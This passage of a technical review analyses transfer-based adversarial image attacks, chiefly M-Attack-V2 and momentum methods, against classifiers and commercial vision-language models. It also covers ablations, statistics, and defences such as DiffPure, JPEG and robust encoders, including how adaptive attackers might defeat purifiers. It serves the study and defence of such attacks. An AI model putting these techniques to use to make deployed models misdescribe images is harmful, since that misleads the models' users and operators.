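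In defence of the newer optimisers, Tao and colleagues point to a practical drawback of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, besides the question of convergence. Both methods set the step size from the total number of steps, so trying a different number means starting again. Tao and colleagues intend their adaptive scaling to be added to existing attacks rather than compete with them. As far as they know, combining it with NCS gives the best transfer of any optimisation-based attack. The 2026 review does not include that combination, so others have yet to test the claim.

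Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that attacks which converge faster tend to transfer better. Their results only partly support this, because one of the three papers they cite for it introduced AI-FGTM, which did worse than MI-FGSM. They have stronger evidence that flat maxima improve transfer, since MEF and PGN were the top two gradient-based attacks, though both also average many gradients.

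### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks, which try to make the victim model output a chosen class, need more steps than untargeted ones. The 2026 review allows them 300 steps, in line with *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao et al., 2021), which introduced the Logit attack.

Targeted attacks are hard to transfer partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly disappears once the surrogate assigns the target class a high probability, even though another model may still assign it a low one. The Logit attack avoids this by maximising the target class's logit directly. MI-FGSM's normalisation also scales up a small gradient, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction, which still depends partly on the probabilities the surrogate assigns to other classes.

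Against the same victim models, the Logit attack averaged 19.6% on convolutional networks and 10.8% on transformers. It reached only 57.2% on its own surrogate, where several other attacks reached nearly 100%, so these settings may not have suited it. Two attacks designed for targeted use did much better. CFM, which mixes in features from clean images, averaged 54.7% on convolutional networks and 42.4% on transformers. The Everywhere attack, which works on many small regions of the image at once, averaged 60.5% and 49.1%, respectively.

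A method's success at untargeted attacks poorly predicts its success at targeted ones. The next table compares three augmentation methods from the review, all run on ResNet-50 with ε = 16.

| Augmentation | Untargeted, convolutional victims | Untargeted, transformer victims | Targeted, convolutional victims | Targeted, transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
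| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 94.4% | 77.1% | 22.7% | 30.1% |
| L2T (learns which transformations to combine) | 93.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 73.7% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T, which was designed for untargeted use, beats Everywhere on all seven victim models, although they name Everywhere as the best of the targeted augmentation attacks.

These rates also depend heavily on the perturbation budget. At ε = 4, most of the targeted attacks tested in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* had success rates near 0%.

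Neither large benchmark compares MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and PGN as targeted attacks, so it is unknown which would do best under a common protocol. A comparison should also vary the decay factor μ, because μ = 1 may work less well over 300 steps than over ten.

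## How much does replay add against vision-language models?

M-Attack-V2 is a targeted attack that alters a photograph to make a vision-language model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. It succeeds more often than M-Attack, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from replaying old gradients, because M-Attack-V2 changes several things at once and most of the tests use only 100 pairs of images.

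### How the attacks are scored

Zhao and colleagues pair 100 photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition with 100 target pictures and build each adversarial image with ε = 16 and 300 steps. They then ask the victim model to describe the result. Keyword matching counts how often the description matches a quarter, half or all of the words that people chose for the target picture. A language model also rates how close the description is to the target, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success. The success rates below are based on the language model's ratings unless keywords are mentioned.

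In the October 2026 version of the paper, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the victims. Success rates on Sol are almost the same as on GPT-6 Astra, so there is little sign that Sol favors its own descriptions. *V-Attack*, a study of attacks that change one object in a picture, compared four judges. For answers written by GPT-4o, the average caption score was 0.668 with GPT-4o as the judge and between 0.645 and 0.678 with the other three. These four judges had a simpler task than Sol, though, because they only checked which object the answer named.

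The threshold affects the measured success rate more than the choice of judge does. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on only 22.4% of images at a threshold of 0.8, and on 6.4% at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues had measured 95% at 0.3, so many successes must be descriptions that only loosely resemble the target. Success rates are also much lower under the strictest keyword measure, which requires all the keywords to match. Against GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 76% of the time according to the judge, but met this requirement for only 18% of the images.

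The loosest keyword measure has the opposite fault, as it probably counts some coincidental matches as successes. AttackVLM, an older attack, fooled Luna only 2% to 4% of the time according to the judge, but its images matched a quarter of the keywords 11% to 18% of the time.

### Results for the whole attack

The table gives success rates (%) on the six commercial models in the October version. The larger test has 1,000 pairs, including the original 100, and leaves out Claude Sonnet 5.5.

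| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

M-Attack-V2 wins every comparison. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 pairs, so a 20-point lead could be much larger or smaller on other images. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs, so the 25-point lead on Astra is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

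The original 100 pairs seem to be easier than the rest, because M-Attack's success rate fell by 8 to 16 points on four of the five models when the test grew to 1,000 pairs. A sample of 100 can be more representative than this. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), results on 100 pairs were within 3 points of results on the full 1,000.

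Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 100% on GPT-5 to 60% on the newer GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 30% on Claude 4.0 to 97% on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rates for the two older models are from the February version.

For comparison, FOA-Attack (2025) matches the embeddings of individual image patches as well as the whole image. On the 1,000 pairs it succeeded 36% of the time on Astra, 33% on Sol and 24% on Luna. It beat M-Attack on Astra and Sol but stayed well below M-Attack-V2. MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), supplements the CLIP surrogates with InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. On the 100 pairs it reached 48% on Astra, 38% on Sol and 49% on Luna, and 98% to 100% on the other three victims,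 slightly above M-Attack-V2.

When Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the same five surrogates as MPCAttack, its success rate was 74% on Astra, 62% on Sol and 81% on Luna, which was 24 to 32 points higher than MPCAttack's. They also added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to M-Attack-V2's usual four encoders, which raised its success rate on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested M-Attack-V2 with overhead images and chest X-rays as the starting pictures, keeping the same targets. Against Claude 3.7, success rose from 48% with M-Attack to 73% with M-Attack-V2 on the overhead images, and from 31% to 83% on the X-rays. Against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, M-Attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time, and M-Attack-V2's success rates ranged from 1 point lower to 6 points higher.

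### Smaller budgets and larger perturbations

The advantage remains at smaller perturbation budgets. Each cell in the next table gives the success rates (%) of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, in that order.

| Victim | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 / 13 | 23 / 44 | 40 / 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 / 20 | 18 / 51 | 40 / 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 / 19 | 12 / 49 | 24 / 58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 / 57 | 75 / 98 | 95 / 100 |
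| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 / 20 | 47 / 69 | 88 / 94 |

At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 at least doubles M-Attack's success rate on all five models, but it still fails on at least 80% of the images against four of them.

Larger perturbations accounted for a good part of momentum's advantage in the classifier experiments, but they cannot explain most of the improvement on the GPT-6 models. M-Attack-V2 does change the image more than M-Attack at the same ε. With ε = 16, the root mean square change per pixel value is about 11 levels for M-Attack-V2 and 9 for M-Attack. But with ε = 8, M-Attack-V2 changes it by only about 6 levels and still beats M-Attack at ε = 16 on four of the five models. The exception is Gemini, where M-Attack-V2 scores 69% and M-Attack 88%.

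It also makes little difference to how often people notice the perturbations. When ten participants were asked to pick out the perturbed images from a mixed set of attacks at ε = 16, they flagged 30% of M-Attack's images and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

M-Attack-V2 also uses four CLIP encoders, one more than M-Attack, so part of its lead could come from the extra surrogate. Evidence from another attack suggests that the extra encoder contributes little. When *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) added the same fourth encoder to its own method, O-Attack, average success on six commercial models rose only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

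M-Attack-V2 also computes gradients for ten crops per step instead of one. In the February experiments, it was close to its best result after 300 steps, while M-Attack needed about 200 more. A comparison at 300 steps therefore measures M-Attack while it is still improving, much as the usual ten-step comparison measures I-FGSM after it has started to get worse.

### Taking Patch Momentum away

The most direct test of momentum is to remove Patch Momentum from M-Attack-V2 and leave the rest unchanged. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on two older models in the February version of their paper and on two newer ones in the October version, using 100 pairs each time.

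| Victim | Without Patch Momentum | Full attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 66% | 67% | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 97% | +1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% | 58% | +12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 68% | −2 |

Three of the four gains are negligible. The fourth, 12 points on Luna, looks important by itself, but it would be less than two standard errors from zero if the two rates for each model were statistically independent. Under that assumption, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points on Luna and 6.5 on Astra.

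That estimate may be too cautious, because both versions of the attack use the same 100 pairs. If their outcomes differed on only 20 pairs, with only the full attack succeeding on 16 and only the version without momentum succeeding on 4, the standard error would be 4.3 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they differed on 50 pairs, split 31 to 19, the same 12-point gain would have a standard error of 7 points. Results for individual images would show how many outcomes differed.

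Patch Momentum's average gain across the four models is 3 points, with a standard error of about 3 if all the results are independent. The average is only a rough guide, because it mixes two sets of experiments and Gemini 2.5 Pro left almost no room for improvement. Still, it makes a large, consistent benefit across models unlikely.

The evidence for multi-crop averaging is stronger. Removing it lowered success by 14 and 11 points on the two GPT-6 models, 5 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 point on Claude 3.7. The average loss is about 8 points, with the same rough standard error of 3. Momentum was still active in these tests, so replaying old gradients did not make up for the missing fresh ones on the newer models. In theory, a long-running buffer with β = 0.9 removes as much noise as averaging 19 crops, but the old gradients may have become too stale.

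Zhao and colleagues wrote in February that removing momentum caused "only a minor drop in performance", and they called momentum complementary to the other parts. The keyword scores are consistent with this. Without Patch Momentum, the share of images that matched a quarter of the keywords fell by 5 points on Gemini and 4 on Claude, while the stricter measures changed by at most 1 point.

None of the ablations removes both multi-crop averaging and Patch Momentum, so they can't test the prediction that replay helps most with one crop per step.

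### Three ways to update the image

Another experiment keeps the crops and targets of M-Attack-V2 but replaces its usual Adam update with I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, no momentum | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| MI-FGSM | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

MI-FGSM replays old gradients, as Adam does, so the change from the first row to the second is the better measure of replay. That change adds 11 points on Claude but loses 2 on GPT-4o and 3 on Gemini, an average gain of 2 points. Switching from MI-FGSM to Adam adds 3 points on Claude and 10 each on GPT-4o and Gemini, an average of nearly 8. On these figures, more of the benefit comes from what Adam does differently than from momentum itself.

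The difference could come from Adam's scaling, which shortens a pixel's steps when its gradients are inconsistent, or from the buffers discounting old gradients at different rates. The February version recommends Adam because it explores the permitted range better and reduces problems of scale, but also describes MI-FGSM's results as comparable. Testing Adam with β₁ = 0, which scales each gradient without averaging it with earlier ones, would show how much the scaling contributes alone.

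This table also conflicts with the ablation, where M-Attack-V2 without momentum scores 66% on Claude 3.7 rather than the 46% reported here. The ablation may have removed only the average of past gradients and kept Adam's scaling, while I-FGSM drops both. In that case, the scaling would add about 20 points on Claude and momentum about 1. If both tests used plain sign steps, the 20-point gap would have to come from another difference in set-up or from chance, and gains of 10 points would deserve little trust.

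MI-FGSM helped the original M-Attack against Gemini and hurt it against Claude, but it helps M-Attack-V2 against Claude and slightly hurts it against Gemini.

### Does a longer memory help?

In February, Zhao and colleagues reported testing a range of values for the decay factor β. They described its effect as minor and recommended 0.9 as a consistently good choice.

With β = 0.2, a buffer is equivalent to only 1.5 fresh gradients, compared with 19 when β is 0.9. If the attack transfers almost as well at 0.2 as at 0.9, then most of replay's noise reduction makes little difference to the final success rate. That would count against the replay explanation, and β would need little tuning.

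In the February tests, transfer was best with 10 to 20 crops per step and declined with more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some noise is useful because it acts as regularisation, which discourages the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely. Like adding crops, replay removes noise, so too much of it might also reduce transfer. The crop sweep does not show how much replay would be too much, because old gradients are stale as well as less noisy than fresh ones.

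*V-Attack* found that varied crops help even though they make gradients less alike. With crops that kept at least 90% of the image, its average caption scores on three open models were between 0.42 and 0.49. Allowing crops down to half the image raised the scores to between 0.53 and 0.55, but allowing crops as small as a tenth of the image lowered them to between 0.46 and 0.51. Reducing gradient noise by making the views less varied can therefore weaken transfer.

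### Why does GPT-6 Luna have two scores?

The full M-Attack-V2 succeeds on Luna 76% of the time in the main comparison and 58% in the tables on budgets and components. The settings are nominally the same, and the 18-point gap is larger than the effect of removing Patch Momentum.

Some of the gap could be due to chance. The attack draws its crops at random, and the main victim models used their default sampling, so the same image can get different descriptions. But even if every image had a 50% chance of success, the difference between two runs of 100 images would have a standard deviation of only 7 points. A gap of 18 points would then be unusual, although less so for the largest of several gaps.

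M-Attack-V2 appears to have been run or queried again, because all of its scores on Luna, Grok and Gemini differ between the main comparison and the budget table. A stricter judge is an unlikely cause, since on Luna the share of images matching a quarter of the keywords fell from 78% to 53% along with the judge's success rate. M-Attack's scores on the three models are identical in both places, including all three keyword measures, so they were probably reused.

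A weaker batch of adversarial images does not explain Luna's lower rate well either, because it should have lowered success on the other models too. Astra's rate instead rose from 60% to 68%, and Sol's from 61% to 64%. The cause may therefore be specific to Luna, such as a change to the model between the two tests, a different setting, or an error in one of the tables, but the published results are not enough to tell.

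It is unclear from the larger sample which score is right. M-Attack-V2 reached 61% on Luna with 1,000 pairs, close to the lower score. But on the other four models, its rate with 1,000 pairs was 1 to 9 points below the main result with 100. If the same gap applies to Luna, its rate with 100 pairs would be between 62% and 70%, which lies between the two scores.

The conclusion about momentum depends on the choice of baseline. The ablation compares 46% without Patch Momentum with the 58% run. If the main result were the baseline instead, momentum would add 30 points on Luna but subtract 10 on Astra, where the version without it scored 70% and the main run 60%. The ablation correctly uses figures that appear to come from the same set of runs. But every version needs repeated runs, with different random crops and new responses from the victim models, before a 10-point difference can be attributed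 to one component.

The older results have a similar problem. A lower-compute version of M-Attack-V2 with two crops per step beat M-Attack by 13 points on Claude 3.7, so it scored about 50% if M-Attack scored its usual 37%. The ablation without multi-crop averaging should be slightly weaker than this version, but it scored 66%.

Zhao and colleagues also chose their four surrogates partly by comparing success rates on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alternative sets of four had success rates between 59% and 73% on Claude. Because of this selection, the results on those three models may somewhat overstate the attack's success, and the newer victim models are a fairer test of the whole attack.

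### What other groups have measured

M-Attack-V2 also does well in other researchers' comparisons. *One Attack to Fool Them All* measured an average success rate of 69.2% on six commercial models, ranging from 46.5% on GPT-5.4 to 79.6% on Grok 4.3. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* measured 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 64.5% on Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT-5.4 results differ by nearly 9 points, and rates from studies with different images and judging procedures are not interchangeable.

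M-Attack-V2 also outperforms M-Attack under stricter scoring. With the judge's threshold at 0.8, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* found that success rose from 22.4% with M-Attack to 39.5% with M-Attack-V2 on GPT-4o, and from 2.1% to 5.5% on GPT-5.4. Like the other comparisons, this one tests the complete M-Attack-V2, including its extra surrogate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from momentum.

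FOA-Attack's success rate varies widely between victim models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) measured 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Zhao and colleagues measured 97% on Grok 4.7. A component tested on one or two models may look important or useless depending on the models.

Studies of newer attacks tend to test the new components. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an ablation on six commercial models, with the same 100 pairs for every version. The ablation removes local alignment, the adaptive form of that alignment, image augmentation and surrogate weighting in turn, but not momentum. If it also removed momentum, averaging over the six models would be enough to detect an effect of a few points.

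Momentum is often optional in this literature. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), which attacks earlier vision-language models, describes it as a common strategy that can be added to its main method. *V-Attack* gives both an MI-FGSM and an Adam version of its algorithm, but the printed Adam version updates the image using only the sign of Adam's ratio, which removes the scaling. If the code follows the formula, the two versions differ only in how they normalise and weight past gradients, so comparing them would not show what Adam's scaling contributes.

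## Do defences remove the gains?

A model's owner can train it to resist adversarial images or clean each image before the model receives it. Either defence may lower the success rate of every attack without removing momentum's advantage, so the gap between attacks matters as well as their success rates.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds adversarial images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. With θ for the model's parameters, the aim is

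$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to withstand the attack. The adversarial training images are therefore built on the same model that learns from them, which Dong and colleagues blame for poor protection against images built on other models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) addressed this by adding adversarial images built on other models to the training data.

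Dong and colleagues attacked three classifiers that had undergone this ensemble training. They held out one at a time as the victim and built images on the other six models in their study, including the two remaining ensemble-trained classifiers, with ε = 16 and 20 steps.

| Held-out victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, first version | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, second version | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
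| Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Momentum added 18 points on average, within the 16 to 26 points it added against ordinary classifiers in the earlier ensemble test. The training lowered the success rates but did not remove momentum's gain. The two defended surrogates may have helped. MI-FGSM fooled the second version just 15.2% of the time when ordinary Inception v3 was the only surrogate, though using fewer models may also have lowered that rate.

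Lin and colleagues later attacked the same three defended models using only four ordinary classifiers as surrogates. They combined NI-FGSM with scaled, resized and shifted copies of the image, and fooled the defended models 93.5% of the time on average. Resizing and shifting without NI-FGSM's look-ahead or the scaled copies had fooled them 79.6% of the time.

Most of this success seems to come from augmentation and from using several surrogates. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, average success rates against the three defended models were 4.1% for I-FGSM, 8.3% for FGSM and 10.7% for NI-FGSM. Adding the scaled copies raised NI-FGSM to 26.3%, a larger gain than momentum gave.

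### Stronger adversarially trained models

Later adversarial training used stronger inner attacks, such as PGD, and researchers began to standardise how they tested the resulting models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which have full access to the model's gradients.

Transfer attacks have done badly against adversarially trained models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet with ε = 4. The success rate of LGV, which builds its images on many slightly different versions of the surrogate's weights, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the victim was trained with an adversarial training method published in 2020. They conclude that models trained to withstand strong white-box attacks also resist black-box ones. Within one family of defences,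 the victim's size and architecture made little difference.

The budget of 4 is a quarter of that in the older experiments, which makes the attack harder. But LGV succeeded so often on ordinary models that the small budget can't explain its sharp drop in success on defended ones. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the victim model's answer, so mistakes on the original images don't inflate the success rate.

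At ε = 16, momentum also makes little difference against the adversarially trained classifier in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates are 39.7% for I-FGSM, 40.6% for MI-FGSM and 43.6% for EMI-FGSM. Errors on clean images inflate all three rates, so the differences between them are more informative. Momentum adds 0.9 points, compared with 20 on the ordinary convolutional victims. Neither large benchmark tests the full combination of Lin and colleagues on this model, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

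Robust models can also help the attacker. When Djilani and colleagues used them as surrogates, success rose by an average of 6.49 points across attacks and victims. Against the most robust models, the success rate of BASES, which uses the victim's outputs to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets in an ensemble, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. BASES queries the victim, so it is not a pure transfer attack, but the result fits the older finding that defended surrogates work well against defended victims.

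### Cleaning images for classifiers

Some defences change the classifier's input rather than the classifier itself. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to remove perturbations by comparing the classifier's internal features or scores for cleaned and original images. The neural representation purifier (NRP) also uses deep features but needs no labels. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and combines the results.

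DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It first adds noise to the incoming image $x'$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise and $a_t$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. The diffusion model then reverses these steps to produce an image without noise. This process is meant to mask the perturbation with noise and then restore only what belongs in a natural image.

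*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests a new attack against these four defences and adversarial training. Wang and colleagues use the same five defences in their review. The table gives the review's success rates for momentum attacks from ResNet-50. These rates again include any errors on clean images.

| Defence | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
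| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.5% | 30.3% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 22.9% | 19.1% |

Momentum keeps much of its advantage over I-FGSM against HGD and NRP (12 and 16 points), but little against DiffPure (5 points) and almost none against randomised smoothing. One-step FGSM beats MI-FGSM against DiffPure. The patch-wise attack of Gao and colleagues, which spreads excess changes over neighbouring pixels, reaches 38.3% against DiffPure, although it does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on the undefended transformers. A diffusion model may find changes spread over neighbouring pixels harder to distinguish from real image content.

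Stronger attacks crafted on several surrogate models got past the earlier defences of this kind. Lin and colleagues tested six of them, including HGD, randomised smoothing, random resizing and two compression methods, and measured an average attack success rate of 38.9% for MI-FGSM and 90.3% for their combined attack. The combined attack had its lowest success rate, 71.4%, against randomised smoothing.

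### JPEG and DiffPure against M-Attack

Zhao and colleagues tested two cleaning methods on three older vision-language models. The first is JPEG compression at quality 75. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily, where people notice it least.

The second defence is DiffPure with $t$ set to 25 or 75. On the usual schedule of 1,000 noise steps, 25 steps would add noise with a standard deviation of about 12 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and 75 steps about 32. These figures are calculated from that schedule, and Zhao and colleagues don't report them. For comparison, the root mean square change per pixel value in M-Attack-V2's images is about 11 levels.

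Each cell gives the success rates of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, in that order.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91% / 97% | 34% / 68% | 76% / 82% |
| DiffPure, $t$ = 25 | 43% / 72% | 10% / 20% | 32% / 56% |
| DiffPure, $t$ = 75 | 4% / 7% | 2% / 6% | 5% / 8% |

JPEG compression hardly lowers M-Attack-V2's success rates on GPT-4o and Claude, which are 99% and 67% without a defence. The rate on Gemini falls further, from 97% to 82%. The original M-Attack loses only 3 or 4 percentage points on GPT-4o and Claude, although Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks "substantially degrade" under JPEG.

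The rounding helps explain why JPEG has so little effect. At quality 75, JPEG uses its standard brightness table to round the strengths of the coarsest patterns to multiples of about 5 to 8 and those of the finest to multiples of about 50. A perturbation of 11 levels that varied randomly from pixel to pixel would lose most of its fine patterns but keep its coarse ones. M-Attack's perturbations contain recognisable shapes from the target picture, and those shapes depend largely on coarse patterns.

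DiffPure at $t$ = 25 removes much more, yet M-Attack-V2 keeps its lead over M-Attack. On GPT-4o the lead grows to 29 points. Without a defence, both attacks had success rates close to 100% on GPT-4o, which left little room for a gap, so the larger lead doesn't necessarily show that M-Attack-V2 is specially suited to surviving purification. On Claude, M-Attack-V2 succeeds about twice as often as M-Attack both with and without DiffPure. M-Attack-V2's larger perturbation may also help it.

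At $t$ = 75 the advantage is no longer measurable. No attack exceeds 8% on any of the three models, and M-Attack-V2 leads the next-best attack by 1 to 3 images out of 100. AnyAttack, an older method that scored only 3% to 5% under JPEG, reaches 7% on Gemini, against M-Attack-V2's 8%. Some of these successes may be lenient ratings by the judge. Zhao and colleagues describe purification at this strength as close to regenerating the image.

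All these tests use the complete M-Attack-V2. Repeating them with Patch Momentum removed would show whether replay makes the perturbation more durable.

### What purification costs

Zhao and colleagues do not report how either defence affects clean images, and any damage would not show up in their success measure. A targeted attack counts as failed whenever the model does not describe the target, so a purifier that ruined every image would count as a perfect defence.

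Tests on classifiers suggest the damage can be serious. *NatADiff* (2025) attributes some errors under DiffPure to the diffusion model's failure to recover the original image. NCF, an attack that changes an image's colours, transferred markedly better with DiffPure than without it.

Purifiers also depend on their training data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) applied a DiffPure model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to the similar CIFAR-100. Accuracy on adversarial images fell from 89.45% to 69.0%. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and is harder to classify, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop. The problem is more pressing for vision-language models, which receive documents, screenshots and medical scans as well as photographs.

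DiffPure is also slow. By the figures in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025), it takes about 160 and 210 times as much computation as NRP, not counting the time to train either purifier. The paper's own defence, designed against transfer attacks, was slightly less effective than DiffPure but reduced clean accuracy less.

### Attackers who expect the defence

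The M-Attack tests also assume that the attacker does not prepare for the defence. An adaptive attacker would include a purifier $D$ in the objective and raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,T}\big[\cos\big(f(T(D(x'))),\,f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)\big]$$

where $T$ is a random crop and the average also covers the purifier's random noise. Every gradient would then depend on a new draw of that noise as well as on the crop. Replay could in principle average out both, but the gradients would be more expensive and probably noisier. No experiment on M-Attack-V2 tests this.

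An attacker may not need access to the exact purifier a defender uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* generated untargeted adversarial images at ε = 4 through DDIM, a faster way of running a diffusion model, and tested them against JPEG, DiffPure and several other purifiers. The attacks transferred strongly between purifiers and remained effective even though DiffPure visibly altered the images. Djilani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preprocessing unknown to the attacker made black-box attacks seven times less effective, while attacks designed with the preprocessing in mind easily overcame it. The results at $t$ = 75 may therefore overstate how well DiffPure would protect a vision-language model against attackers who know about it.

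The tests also don't cover current models. Zhao and colleagues ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but not on the GPT-6 models or Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2's success rate without defences varies widely among these newer models, so the older results give little idea of how often the attack would succeed on them after cleaning.

### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training can also protect a vision-language model's image encoder, which is usually a CLIP encoder. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), fine-tuning that encoder takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes the encoder once, then replaces the original with it in models such as LLaVA, an open vision-language model.

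TeCoA, the first method of this kind, uses labelled images. Its successor FARE needs no labels. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning struggles to preserve CLIP's performance on natural images, so FARE keeps the new encoder's output for a perturbed image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

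This is directly relevant to M-Attack, which moves an image's embedding towards that of another picture. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) combines FARE's image encoder with a text encoder that resists small spelling changes but offers no obvious protection against altered pixels.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) distinguishes such fine-tuning from methods that learn more robust text prompts and from defences that act only when the model is in use. Purification belongs to the last group. CLIPure cleans the CLIP embedding instead of the pixels. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents DiffCAP, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, and compares it with DiffPure, CLIPure, TeCoA and FARE on captioning, answering questions about images, and classification.

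The main attacks in that comparison are APGD (an automatic version of PGD) and an attack adapted to the defence. APGD has a momentum term, but it takes its gradients from the vision-language model itself rather than a surrogate. These results therefore don't show how well robust encoders or the newer purifiers would withstand momentum-based transfer attacks such as M-Attack-V2.

A defence that withstands strong white-box attacks is likely to withstand transfer attacks at the same perturbation budget, because a white-box attacker could use any perturbation that a transfer attacker could. But common versions of TeCoA and FARE train with ε of 2 or 4, while M-Attack-V2 normally uses 16. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* cites an earlier finding that larger transferred perturbations can evade a model trained on small ones. A useful test would put a FARE encoder into an open vision-language model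 and attack it with M-Attack-V2 at ε = 4, 8 and 16, with and without Patch Momentum. The test should also include robust encoders among the surrogates, since attackers can download them too.
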